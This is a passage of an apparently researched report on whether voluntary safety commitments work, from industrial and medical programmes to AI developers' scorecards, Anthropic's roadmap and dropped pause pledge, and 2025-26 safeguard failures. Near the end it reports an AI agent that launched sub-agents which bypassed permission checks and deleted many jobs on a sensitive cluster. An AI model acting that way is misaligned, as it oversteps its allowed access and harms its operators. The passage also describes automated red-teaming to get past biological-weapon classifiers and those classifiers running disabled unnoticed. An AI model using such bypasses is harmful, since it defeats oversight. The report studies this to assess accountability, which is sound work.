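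The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member could have truthfully announced a large reduction since signing even if signing had contributed nothing to it. After 1990, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members.

One explanation is that companies shirked. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the costs of failed self-regulation often fall on the whole industry. A company that does nothing therefore still benefits from its competitors' efforts. King and Lenox raise the possibility that the programme drew critics' attention to companies outside it and pushed those companies to improve. In that case the comparison would miss most of the benefit.

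The study also measured emissions rather than accidents. Responsible Care had a code on process safety, but accidents were too rare to be a good measure of a company's performance. So we can't tell from the study whether the programme made another disaster like Bhopal less likely.

Other voluntary environmental programmes have a mixed record. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite four studies that found no benefit, two that found worse results among participants and five that found reductions in pollution. Both studies that found worse results, one by King and Lenox and the other by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, examined Responsible Care. This count is a crude summary, especially since several of the studies share authors, but the findings vary too much to conclude that voluntary programmes generally work or that they don't.

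### Do certificates make workplaces safer?

Selection is a problem here too, because safer workplaces may be the ones that seek a certificate. An invented example shows how to separate selection from the certificate's effect. Factories that will later get a certificate have 9 injuries a year per 100 workers, and similar factories have 10. A few years later, the rates are 6.5 and 9. Comparing only the later rates gives a gap of 2.5, but 1 of that existed before certification. The other 1.5 is the certificate's effect, provided that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

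Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, compared US workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001 with similar uncertified ones, using certification records from 1995 to 2016 and injury data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Workplaces that sought the certificate already had fewer injuries and illnesses. Certification then reduced the number of cases by an estimated 20%, and the number that led to a job transfer or restricted work by an estimated 24%.

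By contrast, *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) found little sign that certification reduced accidents in Denmark. It compared 805 workplaces that adopted a certified safety system with 12,297 that did not. The adopters' risk of severe accidents was already 14% lower two years before certification, and it was 15% lower three years after. Their reportable accidents of all kinds did not fall relative to the other workplaces either.

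The Danish figures contradict the American ones only weakly. If the two Danish estimates for severe accidents are independent, their margins of error allow anything from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 18% after certification. That range just excludes the American estimate of a 20% reduction, but it includes a 10% reduction. The studies also measured different things, since the American estimate is for injuries, most of which are not severe accidents.

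Timing may explain some of the disagreement. A company often prepares for a certifier's visit for a year or more, and Dyreborg and colleagues acknowledge that the adopters may have become safer during this period. Improvements a company makes to get the certificate are a benefit of certification, but they will look like selection in a study that starts counting too late.

In both studies, certified workplaces were safer than comparable uncertified ones, so a customer can use certification to choose a safer supplier. A government deciding whether to push more companies to certify needs to know how much certification itself reduces injuries, which could be anywhere from a negligible amount to about a fifth.

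Evidence on environmental certificates is similarly uneven. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, a study of thousands of American factories, found that the environmental standard ISO 14001 attracted cleaner companies, which then improved further. Responsible Care had shown neither pattern, and the study suggests that independent verification explains the difference. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of “Sustainable” Certification*, a review of schemes that certify goods and services, found only 37 relevant studies. Of these, 14 used methods likely to give credible results, and 6 of those 14 found a benefit.

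Certification can also change which problems a company works on. In *Making work environment auditable*, Hohnen and Hasle studied certified safety systems in Denmark and found that certification had changed the topics the systems addressed, and that even companies that met the standard had trouble with more complex workplace problems. An auditor can check whether a machine has a guard more easily than whether its operators are too exhausted to be careful.

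### Targets that disappeared

Corporate emissions targets are useful to study because they come with a number and a deadline. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that Finnair, Finland's national airline, had a target for 2020, but its financial statements did not mention the target when that year came. The airline had instead set new targets for 2025 and 2045.

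*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020. The companies had reported these targets to CDP, the largest source of corporate climate disclosures. By the companies' own accounts, 633 (61%) met their targets and 88 (8.5%) missed them. The other 320 (31%) stopped reporting on their targets before disclosing an outcome.

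Among companies that reported an outcome, 88% met their targets. Jiang and colleagues used disclosed emissions to infer the outcomes for some of the companies that didn't report one, and found that 63% of those would have missed their targets. If that rate holds for all 320 companies that didn't report an outcome, the overall success rate was about 72%.

Companies whose targets disappeared had not always failed to meet them. On average, they cut their emissions about as much as companies that reported success, and some had replaced the old target with a more ambitious one. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether the targets caused any of the reductions. Companies with 2020 targets had better environmental performance than others that reported to CDP, so differences between the companies that set targets and those that didn't could explain part of the reductions.

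Jiang and colleagues found that missing a target had no significant effect on companies' share prices, shareholder proposals, media sentiment or environmental ratings. The media covered only three of the 88 failures, and all three companies had admitted them in their own reports. Shares in two of these companies, Kraft Heinz and FedEx, fell by 5.8% and 4.2% relative to expectations around the time of the news articles. Two cases can't establish that the coverage caused the falls, but they suggest that companies have an incentive to hide their failures, because those that did so escaped media attention.

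Announcing a target, by contrast, made media coverage of a company more favorable and improved its environmental ratings. Companies therefore benefited years before anyone could know whether they would meet their targets. AI developers face a similar incentive if the press covers new safety commitments but not their quiet removal.

Some companies evidently intend to meet the emissions targets they announce. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) studied 2,417 announcements in *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* and found that share prices tended to fall after an announcement, and fell more when the company's disclosures were more credible. Companies whose shares fell more later cut their emissions more. Investors could apparently tell which targets would be expensive for the company.

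### One checklist, two results

The World Health Organization (WHO) surgical checklist has 19 items. Staff go through them together at set points in an operation to confirm, for example, that they have the right patient. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (Haynes et al., 2009) reports that after a diverse group of hospitals introduced the checklist, the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and the death rate in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. The WHO estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year, and thousands of hospitals adopted the checklist.

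Ontario then made surgical checklists nearly universal. From July 2010, the province required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes in the three months before each hospital introduced a checklist with those in the three months after, across 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 procedures. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

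The checklists may still have helped. The margin of error for deaths runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, which excludes the near-halving in the first study but not a modest benefit. If the checklists caused the observed difference, they prevented about 64 deaths in three months, a large benefit for such a simple measure. But Urbach and colleagues point out that surgical outcomes tend to improve over time anyway.

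The effect may have been so much smaller than in the first study because staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Ontario's hospitals reported at least 98% compliance after June 2010. According to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health argued in an editorial that such figures were unlikely to be true. In one Dutch hospital where the checklist was mandatory, staff completed it fully in only 39% of operations.

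If Ontario's true completion rate was also 39%, and completing the checklist prevents 47% of deaths, as in the first study, multiplying the two gives an expected reduction in deaths of 18%, just within Ontario's margin of error. Staff marking the checklist complete without doing it could therefore almost explain, by itself, the gap between the two studies' results. But Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* notes that the hospitals in the first study didn't complete every item either and still reported a large improvement.

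The Dutch hospital's results are probably weaker evidence for full completion than they seem. After the hospital introduced the checklist, the odds of death fell by 77% among patients whose checklist was fully completed and rose by 57% among those whose checklist was not. Skipping a new checklist should only return patients to the old risk, so staff probably skipped it more often when a patient was already in danger. Urbach and colleagues also think this kind of selection explains much of the difference.

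Another explanation is that Ontario's patients had less to gain. About 61% of the procedures were outpatient, and a fifth were eye operations. This could explain the smaller change in complications, but it doesn't explain the result for deaths well. The death rate among Ontario's inpatients was 1.71% before the checklist, similar to the 1.5% in the first study, and fell only to 1.58% afterward.

It seems more likely that the first study exaggerated the effect. It had no control group, and its hospitals knew researchers were watching them, which can improve performance by itself. Chance and selective publication also make checklists look more effective in the wider literature. In Ontario, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after introducing a checklist, and three had significantly more. The six with fewer complications would have been more likely to publish their results.

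Implementation probably mattered too. Most Ontario hospitals offered some kind of educational programme, but the province did not require formal team training, which had accompanied the checklist in several of the other studies that found large effects. Better teamwork may have produced the benefit in those studies, and it is harder to mandate than a checklist.

An AI developer that pilots a safeguard with an enthusiastic team could make the same mistake. Even if it reports the pilot honestly, the results may be better than those it will get once every product team has to use the safeguard and report its own compliance.

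### Few injuries, large hazards

Most of the worker-safety evidence concerns common injuries, and the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery is the standard example of why it may not apply to disasters. Workers restarting a unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent stack and ignited. An independent panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker examined BP's American refineries and confirmed in 2007 that the company had misread its improving injury rates as a sign that it was controlling the risk of major accidents.

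Gloves, handrails and reminders to lift properly reduce everyday injuries, but preventing an explosion depends on working level gauges, maintenance budgets and engineers who can halt a restart. So even if the American estimate that injuries fall 20% under OHSAS 18001 is right, it is not evidence that explosions fall by the same amount.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the best candidate for a voluntary programme that reduced the risk of a disaster. American nuclear operators founded it in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. It sends experienced staff to review each plant and shares what they learn with the other plants. King and Lenox report that Joseph Rees, who wrote a detailed study of INPO in 1994, considered it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

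INPO had advantages that the chemical industry's association lacked. It supervised fewer companies, and government regulation limited competition between them. It also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice gave the Commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one of these cases the Commission ordered a shutdown.

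The evidence that INPO caused the improvement is weak. All American nuclear operators belong to it, so there are no non-members to compare them with. After Three Mile Island, the Commission also tightened its own rules, and operators gained experience with their reactors. Comparing accidents before and after 1979 is biased in INPO's favour, because the industry founded it in response to an accident, so the "before" period must contain at least one. INPO's methods are plausible and worth copying, but nobody can say how much of the improvement they produced.

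### When is safety paperwork useful?

Commitments and certificates create a lot of paperwork, which can take up most of safety staff's time. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety Work versus the Safety of Work*, distinguish activities done in the name of safety from the prevention of harm. Organisations do many of these activities to satisfy regulators, follow their own rules or show that they care. Every morning, a site manager might fill in a hazard form that nobody reads and that never changes how anyone works.

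This argument about how organisations behave explains why useless paperwork persists. After an accident, managers can easily defend adding a form, while anyone who removed one beforehand will have to explain why. The argument does not measure how much paperwork is wasted.

A record can be useful later even if it prevents no harm when it is made. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because federal law made factories report their emissions. Dyreborg and colleagues needed a national register of accidents, and Jiang and colleagues needed years of filings to see which targets had disappeared.

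Both points hold, but for different documents. A dated log of every injury, including those that make the company look bad, lets an outsider discover that a programme isn't working. A signed statement that the company has implemented its safety policy proves as little as any other report of completion, so a company that wants less paperwork should cut these statements first.

### What the programmes that worked had in common

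The programmes differed in who checked compliance and in what a failure cost.

| Programme | Who checked | Cost of failing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, to 1996 | The company itself | Expulsion, never used | Members improved no faster than others |
| Emissions targets for 2020 | The company itself | Almost none | 61% reported success, 31% stopped reporting |
| Ontario's checklists | The hospital, with published figures | A bad public figure | No significant fall in deaths or complications |
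| ISO 14001, United States | Independent certifier | No certificate | Participants improved further |
| OHSAS 18001, United States | Independent certifier | No certificate | About 20% fewer injury and illness cases |
| OHSAS 18001, Denmark | Independent certifier | No certificate | No further fall in accidents after certification |
| INPO | The industry's own reviewers | Possible action by the regulator | Probably safer, but no comparison group |

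Independent checks are the clearest difference between the better and the worse results. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who can investigate a company and have no stake in the outcome. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King adds two conditions: pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and a forum where members can revise the rules. INPO shows that reviewers from within an industry may be enough, at least if a regulator can act on what they find.

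These conditions come from a few programmes that also differed in many other ways, so they are more like informed guesses than findings. Experiments that randomly assigned inspections or changed auditors' incentives provide better evidence on outside checks. But the Danish workplaces also had certifiers and still showed no further improvement. *Making occupational health and safety management systems ‘work’* (2020), a review of research on OHSAS 18001, concludes that such systems succeed only when certain conditions inside the company are also met.

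The criteria that checkers use also matter. Vidovic and colleagues report that some researchers blame the failures of voluntary programmes partly on a lack of performance requirements. A company can meet a requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper, but a requirement to cut emissions by 30% is harder to meet that way. A numerical target still helps only if it tracks the right danger, and BP's injury rate did not track it.

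Someone outside the company has to keep a list of what it promised. In countries that required environmental disclosure or put a price on carbon, Jiang and colleagues found that companies met fewer of their targets because more of the targets disappeared. They suggest that companies under pressure may face milder consequences for dropping a target than for missing it. Stricter penalties for admitted failures could make this worse unless silence is penalized at least as heavily. California partly addresses this problem by requiring large AI developers to publish a justification when they materially change their safety frameworks, which should create a public record when a developer drops a promise from its framework.

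## How far AI developers have kept their commitments, and what the finished work achieved

Outsiders have begun to list what AI developers promised. The most detailed list covers the White House commitments of 2023, which 16 companies had signed by July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company offers bounties to people who report flaws. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had met.

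### What the scorecards measure

The average score was 52%, according to Wang and colleagues. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, the last to sign, came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (One passage in the full paper gives 22.9%, but the scores it reports for individual companies fit only the lower figure.)

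A zero means Wang and colleagues found no public proof. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it in detail. So we can't conclude that 11 companies leave their weights unprotected.

Some of the high scores are just as hard to interpret. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they make no such models. All 16 got a point for joining a forum that shares safety information, because they all belonged to the same government consortium. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms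 prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The promises were also vague. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores before discussing the rest, compared with about 50% expected from random scoring.

The scores also don't measure what the commitments changed. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, but companies have a commercial reason to report this anyway.

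In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit, scored the commitments in twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The scores are low partly because the researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard. But a company that copied the best passage on each criterion from its competitors would have scored 54%, so the companies could do much better using only what is already in existing frameworks.

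This method gives higher scores to firm wording, such as "we will" rather than "we may consider", which makes sense if a framework is meant to let outsiders predict what a company will do. But a company can still score well if it sets a clear threshold far too high or ignores a firm promise. xAI promised to share its test results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

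The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader in scope. Seven reviewers graded nine companies using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The index is the only one of the three scorecards that grades harm directly. One of its six categories covers safety benchmarks, some safeguards and publicly reported incidents. Anthropic got a B− in that category, and xAI got an F, partly because people used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors. The institute acknowledges that the category probably understates real harm. Grading on reported incidents also favours companies with few users.

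The reviewers decided for themselves how heavily to weight each indicator, and had to assume that the companies' official reports were truthful. At least one indicator, whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence for now, is about politics more than practice.

Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in all three scorecards. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because all three depend heavily on what companies choose to publish, and the index's framework indicators and much of the related evidence come from SaferAI. The rankings probably show which companies explain themselves best, but they are a much weaker guide to how many people a company's safety work has protected.

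### Anthropic's roadmap, goal by goal

A developer can see what outsiders can't, so its own records could fill part of this gap. Anthropic (2026) publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists safety goals with target dates and logs changes. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the original wording of goals the company has finished, changed or dropped, and usually records how confident it was of meeting them. Five of the February 2026 goals were no longer on the roadmap by 19 October.

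| Goal set in February 2026 | Target date | Stated confidence | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | High | Finished on 29 March |
| Start ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | High | Two under way by 2 April |
| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Not stated | Met by 8 July |
| Uphold Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Moderate to high | Partly met, then retired |
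| Find jailbreaks better than outsiders do | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Finished on 6 October |

**Automated red-teaming** produced the best evidence. Anthropic runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders to find ways past its classifiers. In February it set out to build a method at least as capable as the hundreds of participants combined. It then tested an automated system on eight questions from its bounties on biological weapons, against three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

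This result is unlikely to be luck. The 24 comparisons aren't independent because they reuse the same eight questions, but the system must have won all three rounds on at least seven questions. If it were only as good as the best human, it would win seven questions in a row about once in 128 attempts.

The result doesn't show how much safer the classifiers have become. Hundreds of people may find many different weaknesses, and comparing the system with only the best entry on each question ignores this variety. Anthropic says that the system's findings were also more substantial "in aggregate", but it made that judgement itself and has not yet published the details. The February goal also covered chemical weapons, but the reported comparison covers only biological ones. This work can make the classifiers more effective but can't extend their coverage.

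Finding a weakness only helps if someone fixes it. Anthropic hasn't said how many of the attacks it has since blocked, or how well the repaired classifiers resist new ones. The fixes are urgent because a well-funded attacker may be able to build a similar system.

**The data-retention goal** was much easier to meet. Anthropic promises many customers that it will not keep their data. This protects their privacy but makes misuse harder to detect. The goal was to write an internal report on how different retention rules could improve the company's safeguards, and then, within six weeks, either to publish a new goal or to announce that there would be none. Anthropic finished the report three days early and announced that there would be no new goal.

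So Anthropic met the goal in full without having to change how it treated any conversation. It says it has started a major project on data retention for some future models, based partly on the report, and that it expects other internal processes to keep the project moving. If the project continues, the report may prove useful. To judge that, outsiders would need to know for what share of use Anthropic keeps no data, and how much more misuse it detects once that share falls.

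One of Anthropic's goals included checking a representative sample of training data for serious conflicts with Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Anthropic ran the check and found nothing that its existing reviews weren't already catching, so it stopped running the check routinely. A later run on another sample flagged nothing.

There may have been few faults to find, or the check may have been bad at finding them. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the sample contained a serious fault that the other reviews had missed. If the check catches 90% of such faults, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If it catches only 10%, the chance is still about 9%. Planting faults in the sample would show what share the check catches, but Anthropic's update doesn't mention any planted faults. The check would also miss any conflict that Claude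 doesn't recognise as one.

If the check works and finds nothing new, Anthropic was right to stop running it. The useless safety work that Rae and Provan describe persists because nobody dares to stop it. But a company should measure how sensitive a check is before deciding it is redundant.

Anthropic reports mixed results on the rest of the goal. It says it kept the public constitution up to date and used interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, in all its recent system cards. It also tested its arguments for the models' good behaviour on models it had deliberately trained to misbehave, though "not as extensively as we had intended". Few companies in the emissions study were this frank about falling short. Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after its target date. This left alignment, the work of making models behave as intended, without a dated goal of its own, and the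 company says it needs more time to decide which goals would be most effective.

Under its constitution goal, Anthropic originally promised to update the public text within 90 days of relevant internal updates. In July it "clarified" that the 90 days begin when it deploys a model trained on the new text. This rule is sensible, since a draft affects nobody until a deployed model has learned from it, but it loosened the promise by starting the 90 days later.

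**The security projects** were meant to prepare for the world's best-resourced attackers. One was a small trial of how Anthropic's researchers could work under extreme security, with isolated networks and physical protection. Its first phase, a list of the necessary components with rough costs and timelines, was due on 15 May. On 5 May, Anthropic moved the date to 30 September to put people on more urgent security work.

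In October Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components". It had made the list, started implementing the controls on it, and built prototype environments, which is more than the first phase required, but it had not focused on physical security. The main question was how much such precautions would reduce productivity, and Anthropic has published no figure. Other developers are unlikely to copy a precaution without knowing this effect.

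The other project addresses the risk that someone secretly replaces or alters a model. Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether an answer really came from a particular set of model weights. While building it, the company also began to sign all the text that passes between its models and its internal systems. Developers rarely state how much a safeguard covers, as Anthropic did here. The signatures have caught one fault so far, which was rare and harmless.

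One harmless glitch shows that the system can detect at least one kind of error, but an attacker would try to avoid causing errors it can detect. Anthropic could hire a red team to tamper with a model and see whether the system detects the tampering. The company has also renamed the technique from "provable inference" to "inference verification" because it no longer thinks strict proof is necessary. That may be right, but the new name implies a weaker guarantee.

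**The policy goal** was to publish proposals for managing the risks of AI across the industry. Anthropic counts its Advanced AI Framework as meeting this goal. The proposals can reduce risk only if a government adopts them and they work. One of the two goals that replaced it concerns the pace of AI development. Anthropic will publish either a proposal or an explanation of why it decided not to, so this goal, like the data-retention goal, allows for inaction.

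Anthropic was most confident that it would meet its goals of writing a report and starting some projects. It was less sure about the red-teaming goal, which required it to beat a competitor whose performance was measured, and we learned the most from that goal. A developer that wants credit for its safety work should set more goals that it might fail to meet.

Several of Anthropic's large goals are still open. By January 2027 it wants to investigate some cyberattacks with little or no human help, and to keep central records of all its critical development work and search them for suspicious behaviour. By July 2027 it wants to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements. It redacts parts of the roadmap to protect secrets and avoid helping attackers, so outsiders may have to trust its count of completed improvements, though SB 53 would make lying about it risky.

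### The pause commitment

The roadmap is part of a new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. This version drops the old policy's commitment to pause development and deployment if a model reached a new level of danger before the matching safeguards were ready.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the main reason for dropping the company's promise to pause dangerous AI development. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. It writes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic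 ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) adds that it often can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high, and by the time a slow laboratory trial ends, more powerful models are available. The company also argues that it could not meet the strictest security requirements alone, citing a RAND report that calls protection against the most capable states "currently not possible".

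*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, describes another problem with the old policy. Declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. A strict promise can therefore lead a company to assess risks less honestly.

These are good reasons to doubt that Anthropic would have kept the old promise when tested. They explain less well what changed, because competition was expected. The original policy already let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second version extended this to cases where a competitor reached the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards.

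That escape clause is central to the dispute over whether Anthropic broke a promise. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the document, though he accepts that people could easily get the impression that it was binding itself. One commenter on his post recalls Anthropic employees telling him that the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. Anthropic itself used the word "commitment" when it told Business Insider, as Firstpost reports, that it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause".

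The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust and notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. This matters for every promise in this report, because managers change jobs and their successors may sincerely believe that a promise was a mistake.

Anthropic would still delay a model in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Both conditions require good information about competitors, which Anthropic admits it will often lack. In a close race with at least one careless competitor, neither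 condition applies.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first. They thought a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and they don't expect a published report of unacceptable risk to cause the same alarm. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. But they came to a more positive view, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They prefer an honest statement of what Anthropic will do to a promise it would not keep. They also value the roadmap and the new Risk Reports, in which the company must assess the overall danger of its models every three to six months. However, Anthropic still mostly sets its own goals and judges its own progress, since the policy requires outside review of the Risk Reports only in narrow circumstances.

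If a pause was unlikely anyway, the more serious loss may be the deadline in Anthropic's old policy, under which engineers had to finish the required safeguards before the company could release a model. Anthropic says the policy made it develop better classifiers, which it needed to meet the policy's standard for models that could help someone make biological weapons. It activated those protections in May 2025. This is the company's own account, and some competitors built similar classifiers under different policies. Still, it is the best evidence in this section that a commitment led a company to develop a safeguard, and the commitment worked without a pause.

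No release depends on the roadmap. Anthropic suffers some embarrassment if it misses a goal, and within three months it had already postponed one deadline in favour of other work. The postponement may well have been wise. But the new system replaces a condition for release with public goals, and nobody knows yet whether they can do the same job. The existing protections against biological weapons remain a firm commitment, so the change mostly affects safeguards that Anthropic has yet to build.

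### Changes at other developers

Anthropic was not the first developer to weaken its promises. xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks before February 2026, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* documents:

- xAI had promised that outside red teams would test its safeguards. Six months later it said only that it "may" give such teams unredacted versions of its publications. A promise to notify law enforcement immediately became "we may notify".
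- Google DeepMind had promised to update its safety cases through red-teaming. It now says that it may update them if it considers this necessary. It also removed an example that defined a dangerous acceleration of AI research as a doubling of the earlier pace, and began to allow comparisons with competitors' risks when it decides on a release.

xAI's draft framework also contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests, and the final version that xAI published in August had no such thresholds. We don't know that one caused the other. But a company that can rewrite its limits after testing a model will always be able to say that it stayed within them.

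The Future of Life Institute reports that by the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause. One of its reviewers blames Anthropic for undermining safety frameworks "across the board". The dates of the xAI and Google DeepMind revisions above don't support this, although Anthropic's example may encourage other developers later.

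Some of these changes may be improvements. A company can learn that a threshold was badly chosen, or simplify a public document while making its internal rules stricter. The SaferAI researchers point out that outsiders can't tell whether a change is an improvement if the company gives no reasons. Anthropic explained its change at length and kept the old versions, so its critics can argue about the details.

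Evidence that other developers finished what they promised is more scattered. A year after the White House commitments, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. Wang and colleagues summarise the answers as showing progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, with less evidence of progress on sharing information and reporting publicly. OpenAI publishes regular reports on malicious uses of its models that it has disrupted. A count of disrupted operations is closer to an outcome than a list of system cards, but interpreting it requires an estimate of how many operations OpenAI missed. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta answered the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey on their safety practices, but xAI, for the first time, did not.

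Broken promises to publish something are the easiest to spot. When SaferAI researchers checked, twelve companies had produced the safety framework they promised at Seoul, while six others, including Mistral and Zhipu, had not.

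## How existing safeguards performed in the incidents of 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has worked hard to make its biological classifiers difficult to beat, most recently with the automated red-teaming system that outperformed its human attackers. But in August 2026 the company disclosed that the classifiers had not screened any conversations on its human-feedback platforms between May 2025, when it first deployed models with this protection, and April 2026. On these platforms, contractors talk to Anthropic's models and rate the answers, which helps train later models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which quotes from the company's August risk report.

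### Why nobody noticed

A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers flagged, so no suspicious conversations reached reviewers.

The absence of flags could have been a sign that the classifiers weren't working. Some of the people on these platforms were red-teamers who deliberately asked for dangerous material, so working classifiers should have flagged conversations there regularly. A single test request for such material could have revealed the failure on the first day.

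Anthropic's published plan for these protections combined real-time classifiers with offline monitoring and access controls, and described how the company would keep checking that they were sufficient. On the feedback platforms, one setting disabled the classifiers and left reviewers without flags to follow up. The access controls were weak. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) listed manual vetting of users exempt from the classifiers, but outside vendors had vetted the contractors. Anthropic now says that many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about. Such an attacker could probably have got a job as a red-teamer at one of those vendors.

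### What the review found

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent on the platforms during the gap and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming exercises, which left 62. Staff read all 62, plus 30 random red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that could have served good or bad purposes, but no clear misuse.

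This is fairly reassuring about the ordinary contractors, but less so about the red-teamers. If an attacker could get in by taking a red-teaming job, their transcripts would probably be among the 378, and staff read only 30 of those. They found nothing in the 30, but at 95% confidence the whole group could still contain up to about 35 bad transcripts. Anthropic could settle this by reading the other 348.

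The result also depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 missed. If Anthropic knows which red-teaming exercises involved attempts to get biological help, it can estimate this from the share that the model flagged.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises the reasoning that serious help with a weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. That is plausible, but the typical conversation is a poor guide to whether anyone got such help, because a single contractor who came back every evening for a month would barely affect the average.

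In February Anthropic rated the risk that its models would help someone produce a known type of chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". It now says the rating should have been "low", because its February assessment had not considered the feedback platforms. The discovery also made the company think it more likely that there are "other, similar issues unknown to us". This is the better reason for a higher rating, because although the review found no clear misuse, a company that overlooked one gap for eleven months has probably overlooked others. The size of the revision is hard to judge because, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, "very low" and "low" don't seem to have strict definitions.

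Anthropic has found other safeguards that failed without anyone noticing. Mowshowitz quotes its admission that a misconfiguration disabled some training-data filters for several generations of models. These filters were meant to remove transcripts of models that only pretended to share their developers' aims. In another case, an employee whose AI use was unmonitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. (An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to work through a task by itself.) The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. According to rud.is, Anthropic learned of this from the damage. The company believes the deletion was a mistake but can't confirm it, because nobody has a record of what the agent was doing.

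### The attack on Hugging Face

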